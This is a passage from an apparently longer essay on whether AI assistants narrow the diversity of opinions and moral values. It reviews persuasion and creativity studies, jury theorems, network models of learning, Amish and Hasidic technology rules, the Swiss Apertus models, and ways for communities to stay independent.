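A small shift in opinion can decide a close election. Mor Naaman, who worked on both autocomplete studies, told Science News, in *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania would be enough to flip an election. The experiments show that an assistant can push people in a chosen direction, but they don't show that the assistants people actually use all push the same way on a given question. That depends partly on how similar different companies' models are.

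### Do people become more alike?

If an AI assistant raises everyone's opinion rating by 2 points, an average of 50 becomes 52, but people remain as far apart as they were. Opinions converge only if the assistant pulls people towards a particular position, so that those furthest away move most. If everyone moved 4 percent of the way towards a rating of 100, the average would also rise from 50 to 52, but the spread of opinion would shrink by 4 percent. Studies of persuasion usually report the average shift, so most of the evidence on whether AI makes people more alike comes from other research, mainly on creative work.

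Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, gave some short-story writers access to ideas from a language model. Readers rated these writers' stories as more creative and enjoyable, but the stories resembled one another more than stories by people who worked alone. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, since each writer gains from using the model's ideas but readers are left with a narrower range of stories.

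Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants. People who worked with AI produced results that were 0.27 standard deviations more creative than those of people without it, but their ideas were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse, a large effect. The diversity figure is less certain than the creativity figure because only a minority of the studies contributed to it. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes an experiment by Padmakumar and He in which writing with a chatbot-style model also made argumentative essays by different authors less diverse.

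One large experiment found the opposite. Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, asked more than 800 people from over 40 countries to think of creative uses for objects such as a tyre or a shoe. Participants first saw examples from earlier participants or from ChatGPT, and their answers became examples for later participants. When many of the examples came from ChatGPT, ideas were no more creative, but they differed more from one another, and the differences grew faster as answers were passed on. Showing fewer ChatGPT examples did not have this effect. Holzner and colleagues include the experiment in their review, but not in their estimate for diversity.

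The findings may conflict less than they seem to. Doshi and Hauser's writers could ask the AI for an idea and build on it, while Ashkinaze and colleagues' participants were shown AI ideas but had to come up with their own. Participants without AI examples in the second study saw only recent answers from people like themselves, and an outside source may add variety in that setting.

*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) supports the view that it matters whether a person or an AI supplies the idea. The researchers compared metaphors from people who wrote alone, people who received ideas from an AI, and people who used AI to polish their own ideas. The metaphors were most alike when the AI supplied the ideas. When it only polished them, any loss of diversity was too small to detect. People writing in a second language produced more varied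 metaphors than native speakers. This difference remained after AI polishing but was no longer detectable when the AI supplied the ideas.

There is less evidence on cultural expression, but it suggests a similar effect. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI help shifted culturally distinct ways of writing towards styles that the model represents more strongly. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, stories mixed more genres when AI did more of the creative work, but fewer of them drew on personal experience. Having fewer such stories could harm collective reflection, which sometimes depends on first-hand accounts like those of the freed people after emancipation.

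However, people who write in the same style can still disagree completely about a subject such as immigration. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* also describes how Sourati and colleagues analyzed 880,000 texts and found that language models made writing more homogeneous while its core content stayed the same. These studies give good reason to expect that people who take their ideas from one assistant will produce a narrower range of ideas, but much less reason to think that they will hold the same convictions.

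### From policy opinions to moral values

There is strong evidence that AI can shift people's opinions about policy. This does not establish that it can also shift their moral values, for which the evidence is limited.

Someone who turns against fracking after a chatbot lists its effects on groundwater may have changed only their view of the facts, not their values. The success of fact-heavy arguments suggests that much of the measured persuasion works by changing factual beliefs. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also told some models to use moral reframing, presenting a position in terms of the listener's own moral values. This worked significantly worse than just telling the model to be persuasive. The death penalty and voting rights for felons are moral questions as well as policy ones, but the experiments on them did not separate people's values from their factual beliefs.

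The most direct test of moral judgement is *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, a small study by researchers at the University of Hong Kong. Its 53 participants, whose average age was 23, rated how immoral various acts were from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed badly. They then discussed some of these acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to argue for leniency if they had rated the act above 5 and for severity if they had rated it below 5. After the discussions, the high ratings fell on average from 7.5 to 7.0, and the low ones rose from 3.2 to 4.4. Both shifts were still present two weeks later among those who returned. Views about punishment changed much less consistently.

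The paper's summary describes the effect as growing over those two weeks, but its own comparison of the two later ratings found no significant difference. The design also makes the effect hard to distinguish from ordinary drift. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people answer a second time. The acts that participants did not discuss in moral terms had an average rating of about 5.4, so upward and downward drift among them could cancel out and not show in the average. The researchers report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation. Even so, a study of a few dozen young adults judging minor wrongs is weak evidence about whether AI could change a society's view of slavery or of animals.

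People's firmest commitments may be harder for AI to change. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked to chatbots that argued from the values of a political camp. The chatbots shifted attitudes overall, but the conversations suggested that they convinced moderates, while people with extreme views sometimes held to their positions more firmly. If that holds more widely, a persuasive assistant would mainly influence people who are still making up their minds. That would matter because a society revises its values largely through these people.

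AI can also affect how willing people are to question their own views. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports an experiment with 400 people in which a reflective conversation with an AI increased intellectual humility, roughly the readiness to accept that one might be wrong. The gain was about 0.4 standard deviations relative to a control group and had not faded after two weeks. The same kind of tool that can persuade people of a position might therefore also make them readier to reconsider it, depending on how it is designed.

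## Why keep many independent communities?

If one assistant moves everybody's opinion in the same direction, it also moves the people who might have noticed a mistake, but independent communities might still notice it. Social epistemology, the study of how groups come to know things, offers several arguments for this idea. These arguments rest on different assumptions, and some support much weaker conclusions than people have claimed.

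### A hundred and one voters

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published the earliest of these arguments in 1785. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question. Each has a 60 percent chance of being right, and one person's error doesn't make anyone else's more likely. On average about 61 of them will be right, and chance rarely moves that number by more than ten, so the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. Condorcet's jury theorem generalises this to any group whose members err independently and all have the same better-than-even chance of being right. The probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group and approaches 100 percent.

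Now suppose all 101 people ask the same adviser, who is right 60 percent of the time, and vote as the adviser suggests. The vote is unanimous, which looks more convincing than 61 to 40, but it is right only 60 percent of the time.

Most people would copy the adviser only some of the time. If each voter copies the adviser one time in three and otherwise judges alone, the majority is right about 61 percent of the time, hardly better than if everybody always copied. In the experiment on judging faces, people gave up their own answer about one time in three when an AI disagreed with them.

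Partial copying does so much damage because, when the adviser is wrong, only voters who judge for themselves can be right. Each voter is then right with probability 0.6 × (1 − c), where c is the chance of copying. If c exceeds one sixth, this probability falls below one half, and a very large electorate will almost always repeat the adviser's mistakes.

People can make correlated errors without copying one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that a secret ballot stops votes from influencing one another, but the voters may still share evidence, concepts or methods. For example, a witness who lies well will probably mislead the whole jury. In a more realistic version of the jury theorem that allows for this, the reliability of a growing group approaches the probability that the shared evidence points the right way. If the evidence misleads people on one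 question in five, a billion voters who share it will still be wrong about that often.

A simple formula shows how much correlation costs. Take N opinions that are equally accurate, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two of them. Their average is then as accurate as the average of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

fully independent opinions. This is the effective number of independent opinions. If ρ is 0, it equals N, and if ρ is 1, it equals 1. For 1,000 opinions with a correlation of 0.1, the lower part of the fraction is 1 + 99.9 = 100.9, so they count as about ten. More people hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. A billion such opinions would count as ten too. A correlation of 0.1 may sound slight, but in the copying example it arises when each voter copies the adviser a little less than one time in three.

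The same arithmetic gives a reason to keep communities separate. Suppose the 1,000 people are divided into ten communities of 100, with errors correlated at 0.1 within each community and uncorrelated between them. Each community then counts as about nine independent opinions, and the whole society as 92 instead of ten. But even small links between communities remove much of this gain. If errors have a correlation of just 0.01 between people in different communities, the total drops to 50, and at 0.05 it drops to 18. Ten communities with different customs that all consult the same assistant could therefore be worth little more than one. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) makes a similar point about AI agents, whose agreement may be weak evidence if they share an underlying model.

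People should sometimes defer. An adviser who is right 99 percent of the time does better than a group of 101 independent voters whose majority is right 98 percent of the time, and AI systems may be that accurate on many questions. But if everyone copies the adviser, nobody has a separate opinion to use in checking whether the adviser is still that accurate.

Independence also doesn't help when people are usually wrong. If each of the 101 voters had a 40 percent chance of being right, the majority would be right only about 2 percent of the time. A poll on the slave trade in Britain in 1750 would presumably have produced a large majority for the wrong answer, however independently people voted. The abolitionists began as a small community that disagreed with most people, and they won by persuading others over time. The jury theorem does not describe that process.

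### Agreeing too soon

Models of how people in social networks persuade each other over time show that a group can settle on an error even if all its members reason well. *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a review of this research by the philosopher Kevin Zollman (2025), gives an example. A bag contains mostly red or mostly blue marbles. People take turns to draw three in private and announce which colour they think is more common. The fourth person draws two blue marbles and one red, but has already heard three people announce red. The first of them must have drawn at least two reds, which is enough to cancel out the fourth person's evidence, and the second announcement tips the balance slightly towards red. So the fourth person announces red, everyone after that does the same for similar reasons, and the group never learns what the later people drew.

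Groups in laboratory experiments waste information in much the same way. Some participants ignore the earlier announcements and trust their own draw, which can help the people who go after them.

The most discussed model is about what people choose to investigate. *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman, 2007) adapted it from economics. In the model, doctors choose between two drugs. The old one works half the time. The new one works slightly more often, but the doctors know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence in the new drug and prescribes whichever drug seems better. After each batch of patients, the doctors revise their beliefs by the rules of probability, using their own results and those of the colleagues they talk to.

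Early agreement on the old drug is dangerous because patients who take it provide no information about the new one. Suppose the new drug is better, but some doctors who try it have a run of bad luck. If every doctor hears about it, they may all go back to the old drug, and then nobody collects the results that would correct the mistake. If the doctors are arranged in a ring and each talks only to two neighbours, the bad luck discourages only a few of them. The others keep prescribing the new drug, and the discouraged doctors may eventually switch back because of their results. In Zollman's simulations, groups that communicated less took longer to agree but were more likely to agree on the truth.

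Something like this may have happened with stomach ulcers. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, recount how scientists in the early twentieth century debated whether acid or bacteria caused them. In 1954 a study convinced researchers that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and most of them stopped looking. The study was flawed because it used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly, but nobody overturned its conclusion until the 1980s. If fewer people had known about the study, someone might have found the bacterium sooner.

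People may make the same kind of mistake about values. If nobody in a society lives by a certain principle, there is little evidence about what living by it would be like, so a premature agreement to reject it can sustain itself.

Even in the model, though, less communication does not often help. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, ran the model at least 10,000 times for each of many combinations of settings. Zollman had set the better option's success rate at 50.1 percent and the other's at 50 percent. With ten agents who each made 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage over full communication fell below two percentage points when the better option's success rate was 51 percent and disappeared at 52.5 percent.

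The ring improved accuracy less in larger groups and delayed agreement more. At Zollman's original success rates, 100 agents who all talked to each other found the better option in 99.12 percent of runs, while 100 agents in a ring found it in every run. But the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds to agree, compared with 20 for the fully connected group. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that less communication improves accuracy only when learning is especially hard because the group is small, its members collect little data at a time, and the options are nearly equal.

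It is hard to tell whether moral questions fall in that range. The learning is certainly difficult, because evidence about a way of life arrives slowly, from few cases, and people disagree about how to read it. Eight billion people are a large group, but group size in the model means the number of agents who gather evidence separately. A billion people who get their evidence from a few shared sources might behave like a much smaller group, though this is a guess. Rosenstock and colleagues warn that nobody has a good sense of which real communities match which model.

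In a related model, where some agents are biased and try only to sway the others, better-connected groups do better, which is a reason to prefer more contact. People in contact with many honest sources are presumably harder to mislead. So separation might help a society avoid shared accidents but make each community easier to manipulate. That drawback is serious if Wei Dai was right to expect deliberate attempts to change people's values.

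Withholding data is an odd remedy when data are scarce. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest that people could instead keep testing an option that looks worse, or demand more evidence before giving it up, while still sharing everything they learn. In the models, groups consistently do best with "transient diversity", a period of disagreement long enough to give each serious option a fair test. Wu and O'Connor warn that measures that prolong disagreement can also make it permanent. In some models, groups split into camps that never agree, and one camp keeps the worse option. Interested parties can also exploit disagreement. For example, tobacco companies funded research on asbestos to create doubt about whether smoking was a main cause of lung disease.

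### Diversity and ability

In 2004, the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page published another argument for variety, a theorem that people often sum up as "diversity trumps ability".

The theorem is about people who search for the best of many possible solutions. Each person takes a starting solution and improves it as far as they can. Hong and Page assume that nobody makes a solution worse and that nobody finds the best one from every starting point. They also assume that whenever a solution falls short of the best, somebody in the population can improve it, and that one type of problem-solver is better on average than all others.

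Two teams each work on a problem one member at a time, and each member starts where the last one got stuck. The first team is a large random sample of the population. If it is large enough, it almost certainly includes somebody who can get past each sticking point, so it almost certainly reaches the best solution. The second team consists of the top performers from a much larger pool. If that pool is big enough, it contains so many people of the single best type that they fill every place on the team. They all get stuck at the same point, so the team can't get past it.

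The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem is close to trivial. Its assumptions guarantee that the random team contains whatever help it needs and that the "best" team has no variety. Anyone who accepts them has practically accepted the conclusion, and the theorem gives no reason to think that a diverse group of real people would do better than real experts.

That objection is right about human experts. A hospital's best surgeons differ from one another, and replacing them with a random sample of the public would kill patients. But a billion people who consult copies of the same excellent AI assistant resemble the team of identical top performers much more closely than any panel of experts does. A second opinion from another copy may well miss the same things as the first.

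The theorem is less useful on the other side of the comparison, because it assumes that somebody can always improve a flawed solution, and all existing communities may share some moral blind spots. Having many communities makes it more likely that somebody will see a mistake, but only if they differ in ways that matter to the question. Even then, Zollman's review finds that variety helps on hard problems but matters little on easy ones, which most people would solve alone.

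### Laboratory evidence

Several experiments have tested whether groups find better solutions when their members see less of each other's work. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016), groups of six people combined ingredients on a computer to make a cure for a virus. As *Innovation-facilitating networks create inequality* explains, discoveries lay along two separate paths, and the most powerful ingredient required the final product of both. In fully connected groups, members could see all of each other's combinations after each round. The other groups worked as three pairs, which exchanged members twice.

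Only the groups of pairs combined the two paths. ASU News' *The pitfalls of knowing more* (2016) reports that 58 percent of people in these groups produced the most complex innovations, while nobody in the fully connected groups did. When everyone can see an early success, they tend to build on it and neglect the other path. Pairs were more likely to follow different paths, which gave them different results to share.

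The experiment was small: Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?* gives the sample as 144 students, or 24 groups. The task also favoured separation, since Derex and Boyd designed it so that the best cure needed both paths. The pairs did exchange members, and without that each pair would have had to explore both paths by itself. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, which reviews this experiment and later modelling work, reports that an intermediate level of contact can be best, because too much suppresses variety and too little prevents people from combining what they know.

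A larger study, *Collaborative learning in networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012), found the opposite. Mason and Watts ran 256 experiments on the web in which groups of 16 people worked on a complex problem. Of the eight networks they compared, those that spread information quickly did better than those that spread it slowly. Zollman's review lists this study among those in which limited information helped, but Wu and O'Connor describe it as evidence for more connection, as do Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*.

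Barkoczi and Galesic used simulations to show how both results could arise. If people copy whoever is doing best, a promising early solution quickly takes over a well-connected group, while a slower network gives alternatives time to develop. If people instead adopt the solution that most others propose, well-connected networks do better. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025), another modelling study, distinguishes copying from working together on something new. In its model, sparse networks do better when people mainly copy, and dense networks do better when people mainly collaborate. Fully connected groups can get both advantages by collaborating first and copying later.

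Human groups have sometimes done better with slower communication networks on realistic work, too. *Impact of network structure on collective learning* describes a data science competition in which groups with slower networks found better solutions than groups with faster ones in every trial.

Together, these results suggest that communication does the most harm when people use it to copy finished answers. They don't support a general rule that people should communicate less. Asking an assistant what to think is more like copying than collaborating, although someone who argues with an assistant and develops its suggestions may be collaborating.

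In all these experiments, the computer also scored each solution, so once one person found a better cure, the others could see that it was better. Moral questions have no such score. Britons who heard about the Quakers' refusal to own slaves needed somebody to show them that the Quakers' way was better, and we cannot learn from the experiments how that happens.

### Testing values by living by them

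John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that because people are fallible, they need "different experiments of living" as well as different opinions, and should find out in practice what each way of life is worth. Argument alone would not be enough, since people can't fully know what a way of life involves until somebody has tried it.

It isn't obvious how an experiment of this kind could test a value. A way of life might make its members richer or healthier, but that shows it is better only to people who already value wealth or health. Elizabeth Anderson addressed this problem in a 1991 essay on Mill by treating his own life as the experiment. His father had brought him up on the philosophy of Jeremy Bentham, who held that pleasure was the only good and that some pleasures were better than others only because they were greater. At twenty, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy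 if he achieved all his aims, realised that he would not, and fell into a long depression. Poetry helped him recover. Bentham's theory didn't explain the depression or the recovery very well, and Mill came to believe that some pleasures are better in kind than others.

On Anderson's account, a conception of the good guides what people pursue and what they expect to experience when they get it. If they live by it sincerely and find their lives empty, or need ideas it leaves out to make sense of what happens to them, they have evidence against it, even without an outside measure of goodness. Independent communities therefore produce new evidence, whereas in the jury theorem they add votes on evidence that everyone already has.

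An AI system can summarise what past communities reported about their lives, and perhaps predict how a new arrangement would work out. But if nobody has tried that arrangement, the prediction would depend on reports about other ways of life. Communities that live quite differently could also lose their independence if they all asked the same assistant what their experience meant.

Communities make poor experiments. They differ from one another in many ways at once, people choose which to join, and those who stay may learn to be content with little. A community may also last because its members cannot leave. The plantations of Jamaica lived by a set of values for generations, and their owners were satisfied with the results. The enslaved people, whom the owners did not ask, could plainly see what was wrong. Anderson's condition that everyone affected should help interpret an experiment is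 so important because, without it, a community's long survival proves little except that the people in charge like it.

In a model described by Wu and O'Connor, a dominant group ignores evidence from a marginalised group, while the marginalised group learns from both. The marginalised group then reaches true beliefs more often than it would if everybody listened to everybody, because the dominant group, having less evidence, spends longer trying various options. In some runs the dominant group never gives up a false belief. If the model reflects anything real, the people who best understand a society's mistakes may be among those with the least influence over it. Keeping their community separate would then help the dominant group only if somebody made it listen.

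Some experiments are also wrong to run. In medicine, as Wu and O'Connor note, researchers may enrol patients in a trial only if they are genuinely uncertain which treatment is better. A similar principle for communities would rule out slavery, however much variety it added. It would permit far more experiments in communities that adults knowingly choose to join and can leave. The principle is harder to apply to children, because they don't choose the community that forms their values, and some communities would not survive if their children were free to compare them with others. How institutions might protect both the separation of communities and the people inside them is a separate question.

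### Do the arguments need moral truth?

In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann describe the main metaphysical assumption of such theorems as being that one alternative is objectively correct. If moral questions have no correct answers, a large independent electorate cannot be good at finding them, and the 98 percent in Condorcet's example does not apply to such questions.

The assumption is less restrictive than it may appear, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a correct answer only has to be fixed independently of the group's own discussion and vote, and need not hold for all people at all times. Many constructivists can therefore accept the assumption. They believe that moral facts exist but that people in some sense make them, for instance by settling on principles that everyone could accept under fair conditions. If a society has already settled on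 a principle of equal treatment, its members can be right or wrong about whether a particular law violates it. They can also be wrong together, so correlated error remains a problem.

The jury theorem doesn't help a constructivist who thinks that a proper discussion makes its outcome right, because on that view there is no separate correct answer for the outcome to match. But most constructivists would presumably count a discussion as proper only if people contribute reasons of their own. A discussion in which a thousand people repeat one assistant's reasons might fail that test whatever it concluded. On this view, independence is part of what makes a procedure fair, so a society would have reason to protect it even if it did not improve accuracy.

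Moral relativists hold that a moral claim is true or false only relative to a society's or group's standards. They cannot say that many communities together are more likely to discover what is right for everyone, but they can still accept other arguments for keeping many communities, because moral disputes are seldom only about morals. Whether freed people would go on growing sugar was a factual question, and errors about facts can be correlated whether or not morality is relative. A society can also misapply its own standards. Newton may be an example, if he came to condemn the slave trade by the standards of the religion he already professed. Anderson's account of Mill doesn't need a universal standard either, since it requires only that people can judge their values inadequate after trying to live by them.

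Relativism has trouble with dissent. If the dominant standards of British society in 1750 determined what was right in Britain, then the Quakers who condemned slavery were wrong, and they became right only when their view prevailed. A relativist can avoid this conclusion by treating the Quakers as a society with its own standards. The reason to protect them would then be that they have as good a claim to their values as the majority has, rather than that they might correct everyone else. That is a reason to leave them alone, but it doesn't require anyone to learn from them. People who believe in shared moral answers have to want communities to be in contact as well as separate, because a community that has found a better answer can't help others until they hear about it.

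## How could communities stay independent?

Communities can correct one another's mistakes only if they have enough freedom to live differently. A federal system can provide some of that freedom by letting regions decide certain questions for themselves. Pennsylvania's legislature voted in 1780 to abolish slavery gradually, and by 1804 every northern state had adopted some form of abolition. Southern states used the same autonomy to keep slavery until the Civil War. From 1793, federal law helped them stop enslaved people from leaving by letting slaveholders pursue those who escaped to free states and take them back.

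Regional autonomy protects bad experiments as much as good ones. A federation that relies on regional autonomy needs some individual rights that no region can remove. The right to leave is an obvious candidate, because people who can leave don't have to wait for their region to reform.

Freedom of association gives similar latitude to groups without a territory, such as churches and clubs. The Pillar's *How are dioceses handling AI policies?* reports that Catholic dioceses in the United States have set quite different rules for AI, although one papal encyclical addresses them all. Some let employees draft emails and school materials with it. The Diocese of Biloxi requires a supervisor's permission to use AI and forbids using it for the first draft of a text. Protecting the first draft seems sensible if writing assistants influence people partly through sentences they come to regard as their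 own. But the policy covers work and school, not what parishioners do at home.

A group can also have every legal freedom and still rely on the same sources as everyone else. Swiss Catholic bishops and other Christian leaders issued guidelines on AI that warned against giving up freedom and responsibility for convenience. According to The Pillar's *Concern for humanity, relationships drives Swiss religious leaders' AI guidelines*, they used AI tools for the initial research and later for editing and translation. People still did a good deal of the thinking, since a working group from several churches substantially revised the framework and a consultation added more than 200 comments. But churches elsewhere that began with the same tools would probably start from similar summaries of the same documents.

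### How an Amish district decides

The Amish, a group of Christian communities in North America, try to judge how a technology will affect their way of life before they accept it. Their rules for daily life, called the Ordnung (German for "order"), are usually unwritten and differ between church districts, according to Elizabethtown College's *Regulations*. The rules mainly reflect concern about what a device will do to the community, rather than a general dislike of machines. Elizabethtown College's *Technology* explains that the Amish fear mass media would introduce foreign values and cars would weaken local ties. Nolt's *You hold the whole world in your hand* describes an Amish inventor who holds patents and runs a workshop with state-of-the-art equipment, but wants no cell phone for himself or his family.

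According to Amish America's *What is the Amish Ordnung?*, a district's bishop decides which questions about its rules come to a vote. He may refuse to consider a device, but he comes under pressure if enough members want it. Church leaders may allow the device temporarily or wait to see how it affects another district. Twice a year, two weeks before communion, the members hold a council meeting to review the Ordnung, the district's rules. According to Amish America's *What Happens At An Amish Communion Service?*, the ministers first agree among themselves, then go over the rules and ask the members for their *Rot* (counsel or vote). Each member can raise concerns, and communion goes ahead only if the congregation is united.

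If a member breaks a rule, ministers visit and ask them to stop. If the member refuses, the bishop may excommunicate them, and the other members then shun them. Excommunicated members can come back by confessing, usually after about six weeks.

Amish rules often permit a technology in one setting and forbid it in another. For example, an Amish employee may use a computer at a non-Amish workplace but not own one at home. Communities also redesign devices. Ems's *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over* describes a settlement from which about 100 construction crews left each day and needed to make calls. Ministers feared that cell phones would bring secret messages and pornography, so the settlement used a "black-box phone", a landline telephone that connects to the cellular network and plugs into a vehicle's cigarette lighter. The phone is awkward to carry and cannot send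 texts. The crew shares it, and everyone nearby can hear the conversation.

Other communities could copy several parts of this procedure, including trial periods, fixed review dates and close attention to what happens in neighboring communities. One weakness is that the ministers announce their agreement before anyone else gives an opinion, so members may suppress what they know, as people do in the marble experiments when they hear others' guesses first. The demand for unity can also drive out people who disagree. In 1912 a conflict over telephones divided the Amish settlement at Kalona, Iowa, and many families who wanted change left to form a more liberal church. Two years later, seven families moved away because they wanted stricter discipline. Such splits increase the variety among communities, but they may leave each one with fewer people who would question its rules.

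The Ordnung helps the wider society by preserving an alternative way of life, but it is not itself a safeguard for collective reflection because it protects only that particular way of life.

Its protection is also incomplete. Ems repeatedly met people who owned cell phones although their church forbade it, and one minister she knew well had a smartphone and a Facebook account. She interprets this as people being free to adapt tools to their work and values. It might equally show that a rule is hard to enforce once a device is useful and easy to hide. An AI assistant is much easier to hide than a car.

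Some Amish people already use AI. Futurism's *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT*, which relays a New York Magazine story, describes businessmen in Holmes County, Ohio, who use it for emails, contracts and spreadsheets. The historian Marcus Yoder estimates that fewer than half of the county's Amish are online and that under 10 percent of those have tried AI, so less than 5 percent of the whole community has tried it. Those interviewed use it almost entirely at work, though one, who is also a minister, had ChatGPT write a Valentine's note to his wife.

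Leaders of the Gur Hasidim, an ultra-Orthodox Jewish group, set a stricter rule. Israel National News' *Gur Hasidim prohibit use of artificial intelligence* reports that their rabbis banned all dialogue with AI systems, even for work or customer service, but allow some tools that only produce output, such as images, under supervision. The ban targets conversation with AI, which experiments have found can have large effects on opinion. It also forbids members to ask an AI system what a verse means, how to treat an illness, or how to leave the community.

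### Communities with their own AI

A community could build its own AI system instead of rejecting AI. Switzerland's universities built Apertus, a pair of language models released in September 2025. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team trained the models on text from 1,811 languages, with about 40 percent of the data in languages other than English. The team also prepared some 46,000 training examples in Romansh, a Swiss national language with around 60,000 speakers. They published the trained models, the code and scripts to reproduce the training data, so others can inspect and modify the system. A small country or a religious group could start from Apertus without paying for thousands of processors.

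The team wrote a Swiss AI Charter to guide the models on controversial subjects. Its eleven articles draw on constitutional values such as neutrality, federalism and consensus-building, and one requires an AI to support people's independence in making decisions. The team then asked 163 Swiss residents whether chatbots should follow each article. Excluding neutral answers, an average of 97 percent agreed.

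Hernández-Cano and colleagues take this as evidence that the charter captures shared Swiss values. It is weak evidence of anything distinctivelySwiss, because the survey included nobody from other countries, and people almost everywhere would probably agree that a chatbot should be accurate and prevent harm. When ranking the articles by importance, respondents placed collective decision-making, perhaps the most Swiss subject on the list, relatively low. A survey about abortion or immigration would have revealed more about what divides people and whose answer the model should give.

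The models were also less independent than their national origin suggests. To teach Apertus how to answer controversial questions, the team collected sample answers from Apertus itself and from two foreign model families, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. A Qwen model then scored each answer from 1 to 9 against the charter, so a Chinese company's model interpreted the principles that Swiss researchers had chosen. An earlier stage of training used nearly 300,000 examples from WildChat, the collection of conversations with ChatGPT. If many countries built their systems this way, the systems might share errors despite their different charters. Five systems whose errors had a correlation of 0.5 would provide less information than two independent ones.

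A national model doesn't necessarily know its country best. On the Apertus team's test of knowledge about Switzerland, the larger Apertus model scored 60 percent before it was tuned for conversation, compared with 69 percent for a Llama model and 73 percent for a Qwen model of similar size. Those models were not fully open, and the Apertus team had accepted limits on its training data, such as excluding websites that opt out of AI training. Still, a Swiss user who only wanted correct answers would have had a reason to use a foreign system.

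In The New Atlantis' *Why We Need Amistics for AI*, Brian Boyd proposes building AI systems for traditions rather than nations. Orthodox Judaism might have one system and classical liberalism another, and the two could discuss contentious questions under the guidance of human representatives. A chatbot would decline to answer some moral questions until the user specified a tradition.

Giving each tradition its own AI system could keep minority views from disappearing into a global average. But members of a tradition also disagree with each other. For a long time some Quakers owned slaves and others condemned them for it, and a Quaker system built in 1700 would have had to treat one side as the authentic tradition. People who doubt their own tradition also need answers from outside it, so the systems would have to let users move between traditions easily.

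### Does dividing people into groups prevent lock-in?

Separate systems can weaken the feedback loop in Qiu and colleagues' model. A hundred users with trust of 0.1 each way score exactly 1, the threshold above which beliefs lock in. If they form five groups of twenty, each with its own system, each group's score is

20 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.2

Only a fifth of any excess confidence then survives one trip round the loop, and less than a hundredth survives three trips.

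This assumes that the new systems learn no more strongly from each user than the old one did. A developer with a fifth as many users may give each of them more weight, especially if the purpose is to reflect the community faithfully. If each system learns five times as strongly from its smaller group, the score is

20 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1

and the gain is gone. Dividing people further doesn't solve the problem. A personal assistant that trusted its only user to degree 10 would also score 1, if the user trusted it to degree 0.1. Qiu and colleagues make the general point that personalised models only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones.

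A community that wants its own AI faces a trade-off between having it follow members' opinions closely and keeping it from amplifying them. A written charter can help, because it doesn't change whenever users' opinions do. Apertus learned its approach to controversial subjects from a fixed text rather than from continual user feedback. But the charter will need revision if Swiss values change, and the people who revise it may have been consulting Apertus.

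Even if all five groups cross the threshold, keeping them separate can help reveal errors. Each group's belief depends on its own early evidence, so the groups will probably settle on different answers. Only one answer is right in the model, so an observer who sees five different answers knows that at least four are wrong. The observer would have no such evidence of error if a single population had settled on one answer.

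### How much contact?

The groups can't use that warning unless they are in contact, but contact adds to the feedback. Qiu and colleagues' theorem covers any pattern of trust, so it can show how much contact the five groups could afford. Suppose each group's system also trusts each of the other four systems to degree c. The threshold is then where

0.2 + 4c = 1

so the loop becomes self-amplifying once c exceeds 0.2. If the systems already learn five times as strongly from their own users, they are at the threshold before any contact, and there is no room for c at all.

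Users can also reconnect the groups by consulting other groups' systems. If all hundred people consult all five systems and trust each to degree 0.1, the score returns to 20 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1, even though each system still learns from only twenty people. A rule that gave each community its own AI would achieve little if people used the other communities' AIs as much as their own.

These figures apply when communities share conclusions, which already draw on other people's conclusions. If communities shared their original measurements, they could avoid counting the same evidence twice. For moral questions, the nearest equivalent to a measurement is a first-hand account of what happened when people lived by a rule. A town that had banned AI from its schools could publish accounts from teachers, parents and pupils, including those who hated the ban, and other towns could draw their own conclusions.

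Communities need enough contact to copy what works, but not so much that they all copy the first thing that seems to work. They could adopt changes at different times, as Amish districts do when they watch a neighbour first. If ten towns considered the same AI system, one each year, the tenth could examine up to nine years of other towns' experience. Nobody knows the best interval for a moral question, but it would presumably need to be longer for a change in how people raise children than in how they run meetings, because the effects take longer to appear.

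### Meeting again after separation

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has suggested that groups could separate much more completely and deliberate apart, possibly for a very long time. People learn from talking to one another, but conversation also lets each side manipulate the other, and gives each a motive to become smarter quickly to do it better. The groups might continue to deal with one another, but would not genuinely learn from one another until they were ready to reconvene.

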